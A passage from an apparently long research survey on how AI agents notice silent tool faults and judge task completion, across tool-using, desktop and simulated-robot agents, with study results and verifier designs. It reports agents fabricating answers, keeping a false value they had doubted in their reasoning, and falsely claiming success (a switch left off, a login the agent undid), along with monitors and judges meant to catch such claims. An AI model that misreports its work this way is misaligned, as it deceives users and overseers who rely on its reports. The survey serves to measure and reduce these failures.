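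The models completed 72 to 83 percent of tasks when the tool returned the correct value, 51 to 56 percent when it failed obviously, and 28 to 40 percent when it returned a plausible wrong value. Claude Opus 4.8 did best with the plausible wrong values. The models noticed 21 to 34 percent of these errors, well below the rate in Kraishan's trials. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues counted an agent as noticing an error only if it also did something about it.

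In one of their cases, the model GLM-5.2 was asked to choose between finance and pets as the theme for a user's recommendations. The user had read an article about stocks, but the researchers had changed its category to "Pet/Cat". The model then looked at the user's video history, which contained comedy and daily life but no finance. It took the absence of finance as confirmation of an interest in pets and recommended cat litter. The request itself had mentioned an interest in news about CATL, a battery manufacturer, but the model did not use this evidence against the pet theory.

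Calling the tool that supplied the category again would also have exposed the error, because it would have returned the true value. Agents made such a call in only about 9 percent of the runs with silent errors. Even when agents noticed a problem and called the tool again, they completed only 66 percent of tasks, compared with 39 percent when they noticed a problem but did not call it again. Some agents got the correct value but later stopped using it. One retrieved the right time interval for a live broadcast, used it in its next calls, and then replaced it with a ten-minute window it had made up.

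### Half a table reported as the whole

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) introduces RetryRealistic, a test environment for studying what agents report after they miss a silent fault. The agents work with real files with real access permissions, SQLite databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each of the 30 tasks has a known answer and another way to reach it if the first tool fails.

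Kaynar and colleagues injected nine types of fault into 2,100 runs by four models: Llama 3.1 in two sizes, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. A separate model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the known one and marked it correct, fabricated (a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact) or an honest failure.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
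| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| All nine types | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

Partial data, the most clearly silent of these faults, led to the most fabrication in every model. When permission was denied, agents mostly reported that they could not get the data. The 38.3 percent fabrication rate for partial data probably understates the danger. In 84 of the partial-data runs the fault changed nothing, for instance because the reply had only one row, and in 17 it never occurred. If all the fabrications came from the other 223 runs, the rate there was 56 percent.

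In one run, an agent had to add up the revenue in a table, but the fault removed half the rows. The agent added the remaining rows correctly and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The true total was $48,750, so the answer was $16,750, or 34 percent, too low.

The agent calculated this answer from real data, so "fabricated" is a harsh word for it, but a manager who reads the report can't tell it from a correct answer. The reply to the agent's read request also gives little evidence that data is missing. Half a table looks much like a complete table of half the length, so by Bayes' rule, receiving it should hardly change the agent's belief that it has everything. The agent would need better evidence from another source, such as a row count from a different tool. Repeating the same read would not have helped, because this fault cut the data again on every retry.

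The models also differed in how often they fabricated. DeepSeek-V4 did so in 5.5 percent of all its faulted runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0 percent, although their rates of correct answers were close, at 67.6 and 62.9 percent. Kaynar and colleagues calculate that the type of fault explains about 6 percent of the variation in fabrication and the choice of model about 4 percent. Most of the variation between runs therefore has other causes.

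### Changing only the content of the reply

The types of fault also differ in which tools they affect and whether a retry can succeed, so the table alone cannot show that the partial data caused the fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues therefore reran 27 of the tasks, varying only the content of the tool's reply. The fault occurred at the same point, in the same tool, and was equally persistent.

| Reply from the tool | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
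|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Statement that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Replacing the partial data with a plain denial cut fabrication by more than half. Correct answers accounted for nearly all of the difference, and honest failures barely changed. Agents that knew the data was unavailable often found an alternative route that had also been available with partial data. So in most of these runs, agents hadn't looked for evidence of failure, and an explicit refusal was enough to start the search. The effect was large for DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated in 25 percent of runs with partial data and in none with a denial, but small for the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, which fabricated in 37 and 33 percent, respectively.

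Kaynar and colleagues attribute this to what they call silent ingestion, in which an agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees it and builds its answer on that data. Fabrication was less common among agents that retried more, which is evidence against the rival explanation that agents retry a broken tool until they give up and then make something up. Among runs with persistent faults, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0 percent of cases and failed honestly in 82.2 percent. Those that repeated it once or not at all fabricated in 20.7 percent.

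These counts are biased because a truncated table never fails visibly, so it is always counted in the low-retry group. The researchers therefore also counted repeats of the faulty call itself, for partial and malformed data only. In 554 of 609 runs, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8 percent of those runs ended in fabrication. This is consistent with agents accepting the faulty data when they first saw it, but doesn't prove that they did. An agent that distrusted the data and switched to a different tool would also not repeat the call, and nearly three quarters of these runs did not end in fabrication. The swapped replies are stronger evidence because only the replies differed between the conditions.

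### A monitor that checks answers against tool outputs

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor to catch fabricated answers before they reach the user. In an early version, a language model judged whether the answer was made up. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. The final version uses ordinary code for most of the checking.

While the agent works, a second and stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, starts to watch once an error has appeared. It looks for known patterns, such as repeating a call that can never succeed, and can send the agent up to five corrections per run. When the agent submits an answer, the answer goes through four checks:

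1. *Grounding.* Code extracts the main values in the answer and looks for them in the tool outputs. If none appears anywhere, the monitor rejects the answer.
2. *Surface.* If the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
3. *Recomputation.* For sums, averages and counts, code recalculates the result from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects a mismatch. This happens before any rejection for lack of grounding, because a correct total need not appear in any single tool output.
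4. *Drift.* A language model checks whether the answer addresses the question the user asked.

When the monitor rejects an answer, it gives advice and the agent can revise once, so a mistaken rejection doesn't necessarily ruin a correct answer. The monitor lowered fabrication from 17.3 to 10.8 percent of runs and raised correct answers from 45.6 to 56.3 percent. Without the fourth check, fabrication was 13.4 percent and correct answers were 54.7 percent. Some of the gain may come from the advice rather than the checks, since the supervising model is stronger than any of the four agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less with the monitor, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points.

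With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent, and without the fourth check it did not fall at all. The checks compare the answer with the agent's observations, so an answer based on wrong observations can pass. In the revenue example, the agent's $32,000 is the sum of the rows it retrieved. Recomputing the sum gives $32,000 again, and the answer addresses the right question, so it passes. The monitor also becomes active only after an error, and in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs it never acted.

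To detect the error in this answer, a monitor would need information from outside the agent's record, such as the expected number of rows. Automatic warnings on individual tool results have a similar limitation. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) found that they can miss corrupted values inside plausible text.

### Whether reasoning helps agents notice

Kaynar and colleagues also ran their agents without chain of thought, the written reasoning that normally precedes each action. Fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent, with increases for every model and every type of fault. With partial data, it rose from 38 to 52 percent. This suggests that reasoning gives an agent a chance to catch bad data.

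Kraishan's results seem to show the opposite. The reasoning models noticed fewer faults than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 9.3 points overall. The gap was 16.6 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek, though the DeepSeek gap could be due to chance. A third study, *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), supports the first. It corrupted web search results, calculations and reports from other agents, and measured how often 14 models passed the false content on to the user. It tested two Qwen models with and without a thinking mode, and both passed on false content less often with thinking on.

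| | Kaynar and colleagues | Kraishan | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The same agents with and without written reasoning | Reasoning models and their ordinary siblings | Qwen models with and without a thinking mode |
| Faults | Mostly explicit | Three explicit, one silent | Silent |
| Measure | Fabricated final answers | Remarks that treat the result as a problem | False content in the final answer |
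| Result | 17.3% with reasoning, 25.6% without | 9.3 points fewer with a reasoning model | In searches, 58% and 63% with thinking, 76% and 82% without |

The Qwen family shows the largest drop in noticing on Kraishan's measure but clearly benefits from thinking on Yang and colleagues' measure. The studies used different tasks, but they also counted different things, and this second difference could explain much of the conflict.

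Kraishan judged whether agents noticed a problem by what they wrote, so an agent that spots one and works around it without saying so counts as not having noticed. This may affect reasoning models more, if they express their doubts in the reasoning phase and then write a brief reply. Consistent with this, the reasoning models changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. But that figure is ambiguous, because Kraishan counted any next action that differed from the faulty call, including when an agent accepted a corrupted value and moved on to its next step.

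The two studies also used different baselines. Kraishan told all the agents to work step by step, and the ordinary models could write down their thoughts between calls, so the experiment compared some reasoning with more, whereas Kaynar and colleagues compared some reasoning with none. The first few sentences of reasoning may provide most of the benefit, and longer deliberation may add little or go into planning the next step, though neither study tested this directly.

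In both studies, reasoning did not help agents recover. In Kraishan's trials, the reasoning models recovered 2.4 points less often, a difference well within chance. In RetryRealistic, correct answers stayed at about 45.5 percent with or without chain of thought. Without it, fabrications replaced some of the honest failures, which fell from 37 to 29 percent, so reasoning did help those agents admit that they had no answer.

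An agent may also notice a fault without reporting it honestly. Yang and colleagues found agents that questioned a tool's result in their reasoning, and even mentioned the correct value, but gave the false one in their final answer without warning the user. The newer models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted about half of the plausible false search results. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they still switched to the false answer 33 to 40 percent of the time, failing to use their own knowledge as evidence against the search result.

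### Asking agents to check their results

Kraishan tried the easiest remedy, adding a line to the system prompt that told the two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. It made no measurable difference, as the share of silent faults they noticed went from 60.6 to 59.6 percent. Kraishan tested only one sentence on one pair of models, so other wordings might do better.

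Other instructions have worked, mostly where the agent had something specific to check or to admit. In the calculator experiment of Sun and colleagues, a warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46 to 81 percent when the model also reasoned step by step. The model had only one number to check and could redo the calculation. Yang and colleagues found that agents adopted less false content from all three tools when instructed to verify results. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to state a value they had not obtained from a tool, and fabrication after a denied permission fell from 15 to 6 percent. With partial data, fabrication stayed about the same, at 38 and 40 percent. An agent that believes it has the full table does not see that its answer breaks the instruction.

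A harness can go further by making the check a separate step. Zhang and colleagues had three models consider whether each tool result was trustworthy before using it. All three noticed more errors and called the original tool again more often, but they completed only slightly more tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed no more than before.

Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, report a much larger benefit on 31 mathematics problems. They corrupted one tool result per problem. When the agent submitted its answer, the harness returned the answer once with a request to check the reasoning and tool use. Accuracy rose from 72 to 100 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 81 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. When agents had an optional verification tool instead, accuracy stayed between 79 and 85 percent. Agents called one optional tool in 7 of 54 corrupted runs and another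 in 19 of 55.

This is good evidence that agents leave optional checks unused, but weaker evidence that reflection finds errors. The problems were easy enough for a model to solve without the tool. In 11 of the 55 corrupted runs with the compulsory check, the agent repeated the same call and received the right value because the fault occurred only once.

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, separated the effect of the instruction from the effect of looking a second time. Their agents answered questions about small tables, and a hidden program altered a tool's first relevant reply. For example, the altered reply might list Store A as having the highest revenue, $450,000, when that figure belonged to Store B. Checking whether the amount is plausible cannot reveal this error, because the amount is correct, so the agent has to go back to the table's rows.

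Claude Haiku 4.5 got 89 percent of these tasks right in a single attempt. Running the whole task again without mentioning checking, and keeping the second answer, raised this to 100 percent. Showing the second run the first answer and asking it to verify gave 90 percent, and adding a list of things to check gave 97 percent. The plain second attempt did at least as well as the attempts with explicit checking instructions because the fault had already happened, so later calls could return clean data.

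Tao and Yin then controlled what the second attempt could see, running each of 24 tasks twice under each condition. With clean data, a fresh attempt was right in all 48 runs, and a review of the first attempt was right in 47. When the data was corrupted again in every relevant place, both scored 0 out of 48. In a larger set of runs where the corruption could recur, there were 101 cases in which an agent made a relevant check and still gave the wrong answer. In 78 of them, every relevant check had returned corrupted data.

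The high recovery rates in these experiments therefore depend on the faults being temporary. An agent that calls a flaky service again may well get the correct result, but a repeated search of EMDB through ToolUniverse will still stop at 1,000 entries.

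## Computer-use agents that judge success from screenshots

A computer-use agent operates software through its graphical interface, as a person does. It receives screenshots and responds with clicks, scrolls or typing. Unlike a tool call, a click returns no message about what it did, so the agent has to infer the effect from the next screenshot. That screenshot is usually accurate, but it shows only part of one screen at one moment, and the result the user wants is often outside the screenshot.

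### What a screenshot leaves out

A word processor displays the copy of a document held in memory, which can look the same whether or not the file on disk has changed. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a test of desktop agents for blind users, describes an agent that had to save a Word document as a PDF. It opened the export menu and selected PDF, but never clicked the final Save button. A user who cannot see the screen has little chance of noticing the missed step.

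Other facts can't be read reliably from a screenshot. In an example from *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026), the task was to put the video player VLC into full-screen mode. A judge that compared the first and last screenshots decided that the agent had failed because playback controls were visible, but these controls can also appear over a full-screen video. The benchmark's own checker compared the window size with the screen size, which the judge never looked up.

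A screenshot also omits anything outside the visible area, such as an error message further down a form, and it can quickly become out of date. For example, an image taken one second after a click misses a warning that appears a second later.

*Screenshots Are Not State* (2026) shows formally that the earlier argument about indistinguishable states also applies to a single screenshot. If a screenshot looks the same whether or not a setting took effect, no judge can tell from it which happened. But an agent at a live desktop can usually get another screenshot by scrolling or reopening a menu, so evidence missing from the last one is often still available.

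### A Do Not Disturb switch that stayed off

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this. A user asks an agent to turn on Do Not Disturb in the Ubuntu operating system to stop notifications.

1. The agent opens the notification panel. The third screenshot shows the Do Not Disturb switch greyed out, which means it is off.
2. The agent tries to click the switch. The panel closes, and the fourth screenshot shows only the desktop. Cui and colleagues suggest that the panel timed out or that the click missed.
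3. The agent announces that Do Not Disturb is on.

The only screenshot of the switch showed it turned off. The fourth screenshot did not include the switch, so it gave the agent little reason to change its mind about whether the switch was on.

A second agent, which Cui and colleagues built to verify such runs, then examined the same machine. The third and fourth screenshots gave no proof either way, so it took a new screenshot of the live desktop. This showed a notification about software updates, which the verifier took as a possible sign of failure. The evidence was weak, since the notification might have appeared before the first agent clicked. The verifier opened the wrong menu, pressed Escape, then clicked the clock and found the switch still off. It confirmed this with several shell commands and reported that the task had failed.

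The first agent could have reopened the panel with one click. It had the means to find its mistake and did not use them.

### A login that the agent undid

In a second trace, an agent running Llama-3.3-70B also ended with a false claim, but for a different reason. It had to log in to a practice website that replaces its Login link with a Logout link once a user logs in. The agent received the page's text and a numbered list of its links and fields.

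1. It typed the username.
2. It typed the password.
3. It clicked the Login button, and the Logout link appeared.
4. It noted, correctly, that the Logout link indicated a successful login. Then it clicked the link, which logged it out and brought back the Login link.
5. It reported: "Login link is present, indicating a successful login."

The agent read the page correctly every time. The evidence of failure was on the final page and in the agent's own record, which included a click on Logout. A sharper image or a fuller description of the page would not have helped, because the agent did not use the evidence it already had.

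Llama made this mistake in 34 of 89 runs, with rates from 10 to 60 percent in different sessions. Mistral Small, given the same page, stopped after the third step. When three dummy links at the top of the page moved Logout from first to fourth in the list, Llama made the mistake in none of 26 runs. It was probably no better at recognising that it had finished, but the link it tended to click next was now harmless.

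### Drafted and committed changes

In many interfaces, choosing a change and applying it are separate steps. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 2,910 short web tasks, each built around a single interface component, such as a date picker, slider or table. In one task, the page has three similar tables, for orders, invoices and payouts. The agent has to filter the invoices to those with payment status "Late" and currency "EUR", then click "Apply filters".

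After the agent picks both values, the page displays "Late" and "EUR" in the right places. The change is still a draft until the agent clicks Apply, but an agent that compares the screenshot with the instruction may think it has finished. The benchmark's checker reads the page's internal state and also requires the other two tables to remain unfiltered.

Guan and colleagues sorted the failures by cause in two ways. A program that analysed 8,864 failed runs by five models attributed 11.6 percent of them to a missing commit or confirmation, and a further 20 percent to the agent losing an open menu or a selection before it could commit the change. A language model that read 2,752 failed runs by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attributed 20 percent to the first cause and a further 15 percent to the second. The figures are not directly comparable because the two methods used different categories and different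 models.

These figures are shares of failures and do not measure how often agents believed they had finished. ComponentBench checks the page, regardless of what the agent says about it. In the first analysis, more than half of the failed runs ended with the agent repeating an action.

### How often agents misjudge completion

Most of a capable agent's failures end in a false claim of success. *CURA* (2026) reports that an agent failed 71 of 361 tasks and claimed completion in 64 of those failures, or 90 percent. Seven of those 64 tasks were impossible. If the agent also claimed completion in all 290 successful runs, about 18 percent of its claims were false.

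The share is higher when researchers make the tasks deceptive. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return on a shopping site, received a forged success response and finished without checking the order status. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared completion in at least 99 percent of the altered runs, and 54 to 85 percent of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65 percent of the altered runs, but they were wrong in 55 and 58 percent of those runs, respectively.

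The three agents that used only the graphical interface declared completion in 38 to 51 percent of runs and were wrong in 65 to 94 percent of those. They made false claims in fewer than half of their runs, a lower rate than most of the text-based agents, mainly because many of their runs ended before they declared completion. The comparison also involves different agents, so it does not isolate the effect of working from screenshots.

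Agents can also fail to notice that they have succeeded. In *Are We There Yet?*, an agent kept adding sheets to an Excel workbook after it had already added the one it needed. Together, stopping too early, carrying on to no effect and repeating an action accounted for 19 percent of 2,148 partly completed attempts.

### What page structure and stored files add

An obvious remedy is to give the agent more than screenshots. Guan and colleagues ran the same models on the same tasks with different interfaces. One added the accessibility tree, a text description of a page's buttons, fields and labels that browsers produce for screen readers. Another, the separate software framework Browser-Use, provided page structure and a richer set of tools. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

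| Model | Screenshot only | Screenshot and accessibility tree | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 48.9 | 83.1 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.5 | 77.0 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3 | 77.7 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.1 | 79.1 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8 | 81.5 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4 | 89.6 | 95.2 |

The accessibility tree helped the models that were weak with screenshots far more than the strong ones, and GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with it. But the tree changes how an agent acts as well as what it sees. An agent with the tree can name the button it wants, while an agent with only a screenshot has to give the right coordinates, so some of the gain comes from clicking more accurately. Browser-Use also lets the agent take up to four actions per step.

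*VeriCUA* (2026) isolates judgement better because it tests an agent that only checks other agents' runs. On web tasks, adding accessibility trees to screenshots made this verifier reach a verdict more often, but its accuracy stayed the same. On phone tasks, when the verifier could also read stored files and application data, it reached more verdicts and recognised more of the successful runs, with no increase in false positives, and every additional correct verdict relied on reading those files or data.

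The difference makes sense because an accessibility tree is mostly another description of the interface, so it can leave out the same things as the screenshot. Reading a file observes the environment's state separately.

### Telling a stricter judge from better evidence

A completion check can approve a failed run (a false acceptance) or reject a successful one (a false rejection). Making a judge stricter without giving it more information usually reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. In the extreme case, as *Screenshots Are Not State* points out, a verifier that never approves a task makes no silent errors. Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error, so a design is hard to assess from only one of the two rates.

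### Asking the same model again

*CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) adds a check for small models that run on a user's own hardware. When the agent proposes to stop, the harness prompts the same model four more times for an action, using the same screenshots and history. The run ends only if every valid proposal is also to stop. Otherwise the agent carries out one of the proposed actions other than stopping.

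The table shows the effect on OpenCUA-7B, a model trained for computer use, on 361 desktop tasks with a 100-step limit. The counts are averages over repeated runs.

| | No check | Majority must agree | All must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 26.1% | 27.2% | 30.6% |
| False successes | 241 | 232 | 172 |
| Runs that reached the step limit | 19 | 29 | 65 |

The unanimous rule removed about 70 false successes, but the number of solved tasks rose by only about 16, and many more runs used up all their steps. This is still an improvement for the user, because a run that times out is not reported as a success.

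The extra answers contain no new evidence about the desktop, but they can reveal doubt that isn't visible in a single answer. In one of Lee and Choi's examples, the agent had written an email and proposed to stop before sending it. The unsent email was on the screen, and the same model continued the task in another answer. In the Do Not Disturb case, five answers based on the same empty desktop could easily have agreed.

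The check is a weak test of whether a task is complete. Using another model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, Lee and Choi examined 269 tasks in which the check was triggered. It accepted 101 of the 137 that failed, a false-acceptance rate of 74 percent. They report no false rejections, but their count misses some. In 18 of the 132 successful tasks, the check overruled at least one proposal to stop, and these still count as acceptances because the run later succeeded. The check also overruled a proposal in 67 of the failed tasks. The data does not show whether any of those tasks were complete at that point and then spoiled by a further action.

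False successes rose slightly on this model, from 97 to 105, while the share of solved tasks rose from 35.3 to 38.8 percent. CANDID also has a mechanism to free agents from repetitive loops, and some runs that would have looped until they ran out of steps now got far enough to make a false claim. The whole system took 10 percent more time per task and used 19 percent more prompt tokens.

Lee and Choi compared it with a verifier adapted from *VLAA-GUI* (2026), in which a separate model call looks for direct evidence that every requirement is met. Run on the same small model, this verifier accepted 95 of 112 failed tasks and rejected 4 of 117 successful ones. When it rejected a proposal to stop, the agent proposed stopping again 73 percent of the time. The original verifier was designed for much stronger models, so these results are weak evidence of how well it works with them.

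Applying the resampling at every step reduced false successes to 44, the lowest count in the study for this model. But the agent solved only 23.5 percent of the tasks and reached the step limit in 239 of them, so a low count of false successes can be misleading.

### Comparing each claim with the screenshots

A judge that reads a whole run has more evidence than one that sees only the last screenshot, but it also reads the agent's account of what happened. *OSReward* (2026) describes a judge that marked a failed run as successful because it gave the agent's account more weight than the screenshot. The task required the agent to run the command "git status", but the command never appeared in the terminal. Advani found a similar effect in judges that read only text.

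Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a verifier for finished web runs that they call the Universal Verifier. It works in stages:

1. A model writes a list of success criteria from the task alone. It does not see the run, so it cannot fit the criteria to what the agent did.
2. The verifier scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and keeps the best few for each.
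3. It scores the criteria twice, first from the agent's actions and statements and then with the selected screenshots. A difference between the scores can expose an unsupported claim, and the screenshots take precedence.
4. It looks for side effects that the user did not ask for, such as an item added to a shopping cart, and decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

In one run, the agent had to report how well an image-captioning model performed. It reported an improvement of 6.2 percent on a standard measure, but the figure in the paper it had opened was 2.8 percent. The agent had already seen the correct number in a screenshot and failed to use it, which is the kind of error the verifier is best suited to catch.

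Rosset and colleagues compared their verifier with two existing judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, on two sets of runs that people had labelled. They also ran the existing judges on GPT-5.2, the newer model that their own verifier uses.

| Judge | Model | False acceptances, 140 runs | False rejections, 140 runs | False acceptances, 106 runs | False rejections, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
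| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

Giving the old judges a stronger model cut their false acceptances and raised their false rejections in every case, so much of the change came from the judges being stricter. On the first set, the Universal Verifier had lower rates of both errors than either old judge with the same model. Strictness can't explain a drop in both. Selecting screenshots for each criterion probably helped. On the second set, the Universal Verifier accepted far fewer failed runs but rejected more successful ones. The published rates imply that this set had only about 17 successful runs, so one run changes the false-rejection rate by about six percentage points.

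The very low false-acceptance rates also depend on the human labels. The annotators for the second set saw the recorded run, not the live website. If every screenshot looked right but an order never reached the shop's database, both the annotator and the verifier would call the run a success, and it would appear in the table as agreement. The verifier is good at finding errors that are visible somewhere in the record.

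It also requires many model calls. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed about 65, although many of these can run in parallel.

### Inspecting the live desktop

The verifier that found the Do Not Disturb switch can gather evidence that is not in the record. It starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, and stops if they are enough to judge whether the agent succeeded. Otherwise, it looks at earlier screenshots, and only then examines the live system by running shell commands or Python code or by operating the interface.

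Cui and colleagues tested it on Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs of the 361 desktop tasks in OSWorld-Verified, and used the same model for every judge. People corrected the benchmark's automatic labels that had wrongly marked successes as failures. The false-acceptance rates below were calculated from the published precision and recall and the number of successful runs.

| Evidence available to the judge | False acceptances | False rejections |
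|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot | 23% | 27% |
| Last 15 screenshots | 25% | 12% |
| Agent's claims, checked by a separate agent on the live system | 19% | 9% |
| Screenshots and live system, with Cui and colleagues' verifier | 11% | 5% |

Seeing more screenshots helped the judge recognise successes but not failures. Access to the live system reduced both kinds of error, as we would expect from better evidence. On runs by a much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the new verifier also made roughly half as many errors of each kind as the judge that saw 15 screenshots.

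These judges also differ in their instructions and methods, so Cui and colleagues removed tools from their own verifier while keeping the model the same. The accuracy figures below are measured against the benchmark's automatic labels, so they are lower than the 92.9 percent the verifier reached against the corrected labels.

| Verifier's tools | Accuracy | Average steps | Screenshots used |
|---|---|---|---|
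| All | 83.1% | 17.4 | 11.9 |
| No shell or Python | 82.0% | 19.7 | 18.7 |
| No access to earlier screenshots | 80.5% | 21.3 | 18.4 |
| No control of the interface | 79.4% | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| No access to the live system | 78.5% | 6.4 | 5.4 |

Live access adds 4.6 percentage points here and almost triples the number of steps. Most of the gain comes from operating the interface. Shell and Python access without it adds less than one point. In *VeriCUA*, by contrast, reading files produced all of the additional correct verdicts, but the verifier could already use the interface. A verifier that can open an application can often find a setting or a file's contents that way, so the shell mainly saves steps.

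A verifier that can click can also change the state it is supposed to check. Cui and colleagues found that their verifier mostly read the state and rarely changed it, and that it did only slightly worse when it wasn't told to avoid changes. They still recommend running it in an isolated environment with limited permissions. This is easy on a test machine, where a wrong click does no harm, but harder when the verifier has to check a user's bank account.

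### Showing the agent the result of each action

*Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), by Huawei's openJiuwen team, describes a harness that gives the agent itself better evidence while it works. Before a click or keystroke aimed at a particular window, the harness tries to bring that window to the front and reports a failure if it cannot. After a successful input, it waits 0.8 seconds and returns a new image of the window with a success mark. The mark means only that the input arrived, so the agent has to judge from the image whether the input had the intended effect.

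To help keep the agent from leaving a file unsaved, the harness also counts the edits in each window since the last save shortcut and reminds the agent to save after six, although it does not detect saves made through a menu. The agent can read a saved document from disk and inspect its fonts, cell values or layout directly.

With Claude Opus 5, this agent scored 93.5 percent on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 83.4 percent for Anthropic's own agent using the same model. The gap cannot all be due to better feedback, because the agent also studies each task before starting and its harness manages what stays in the model's context. The openJiuwen team reports task scores but no rates of false acceptance or rejection.

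When the team removed the new images, the marks and the window check on 49 tasks, the score fell from 49 to 47, within the normal variation between runs. The agent made up for the missing images by asking for them. On tasks with the image editor GIMP, it asked to see the screen 195 times instead of 61, and the estimated cost rose by 57 percent. For a model this strong, automatic captures mainly reduced the cost of checking. A weaker model might not have asked for the images, but the team tested only one model.

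Neither of the two lost tasks failed because a check was missing. In one, the agent had to convert uppercase text in a document to lowercase. It changed only the passages written entirely in capitals, but the benchmark required every letter to be lowercase. The agent then read the saved file, which it could still do in this condition, and confirmed that the file contained its change.

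## Robots that must decide from camera images when a task is done

An agent using a desktop computer can often check its work by opening a menu or reading a saved file, as the better screenshot verifiers do. A robot has no stored record of whether a bowl is on the right plate, so it has to use camera images and readings from its joints and gripper to judge whether it has finished.

To test whether an agent can tell from camera images that a task is done, researchers hide the true result from the agent and compare that result with what the agent claims at the end. Most of these tests run in simulators, where a program can read the true position of every object.

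### Scoring the task and the report separately

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduced VIGIL, a test made up of 1,000 episodes in simulated houses. At each step, the agent receives one image from its own viewpoint. It can move, look up or down, act on whatever is at a chosen point in the image, or submit a report. It gets no map and no message about whether an action worked. It keeps a text record of up to 20 earlier steps but none of the earlier images, so it can't compare a fridge before and after trying to open it unless it wrote down what it saw.

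Episodes last at most 5 to 40 steps, depending on the task, and the agent can end one only by submitting a report. The report gives a status, such as "success", "fail" or "open", and a short reason. A program then compares the status with the true state of the simulated house. Chen and colleagues calculate two scores:

- *W*, or world completion, is the share of episodes in which the goal is true at the end.
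- *B* is the share of episodes in which the goal is true and the agent has also ended with a correct report.

B can't be higher than W, and the gap between them is the share of goals that the agent reached but did not report correctly. Doubao-Seed-1.8 had a W of 40.4 percent and a B of 37.1 percent. InternVL3.5-38B had almost the same W, 39.9 percent, but a B of only 17.4 percent. A benchmark that checked only the state of the house would give the two models almost the same score.

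The table gives the number of episodes, out of 1,000, for seven of the 20 models that Chen and colleagues compared.

| Model | Goal reached | Reached and correctly reported | Reached but no report | False reports of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 577 | 564 | 4 | 225 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 404 | 371 | 17 | 353 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 399 | 174 | 201 | 49 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 392 | 189 | 166 | 153 |
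| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking | 307 | 264 | 21 | 260 |
| GPT-5.4 | 292 | 247 | 4 | 302 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 252 | 211 | 15 | 650 |

Despite its small gap, Doubao falsely reported success in 353 episodes, about seven times as many as InternVL. B doesn't penalise false claims, so an agent can raise its score by reporting success whenever it stops. Chen and colleagues calculate that replacing all of InternVL's endings with a report of "success" would raise its B from 17.4 to 29.1 percent.

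B also gives no credit when a model correctly reports that it failed, because it requires the goal to be met. Most of these models rarely reported failure. The published rates imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest scores, did so in only about 6 of its 423 failed episodes, and GPT-5.4 in about 108 of 708.

### Reporting too early and failing to stop

Claude Sonnet 4 submitted a report in 92 percent of the episodes in which it had not reached the goal. InternVL did so in only 14 percent of such episodes, but it also failed to report half of the goals it did reach.

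Chen and colleagues studied the early reports using a score that measures how far the agent has advanced towards the goal. Across the ten models they analysed in detail, between 65 and 88 percent of false reports of success came when this score was still zero, meaning the agent had not got closer to its target or changed any object that mattered. The agent either misjudged the situation or used the report to end the episode, and the test can't show which.

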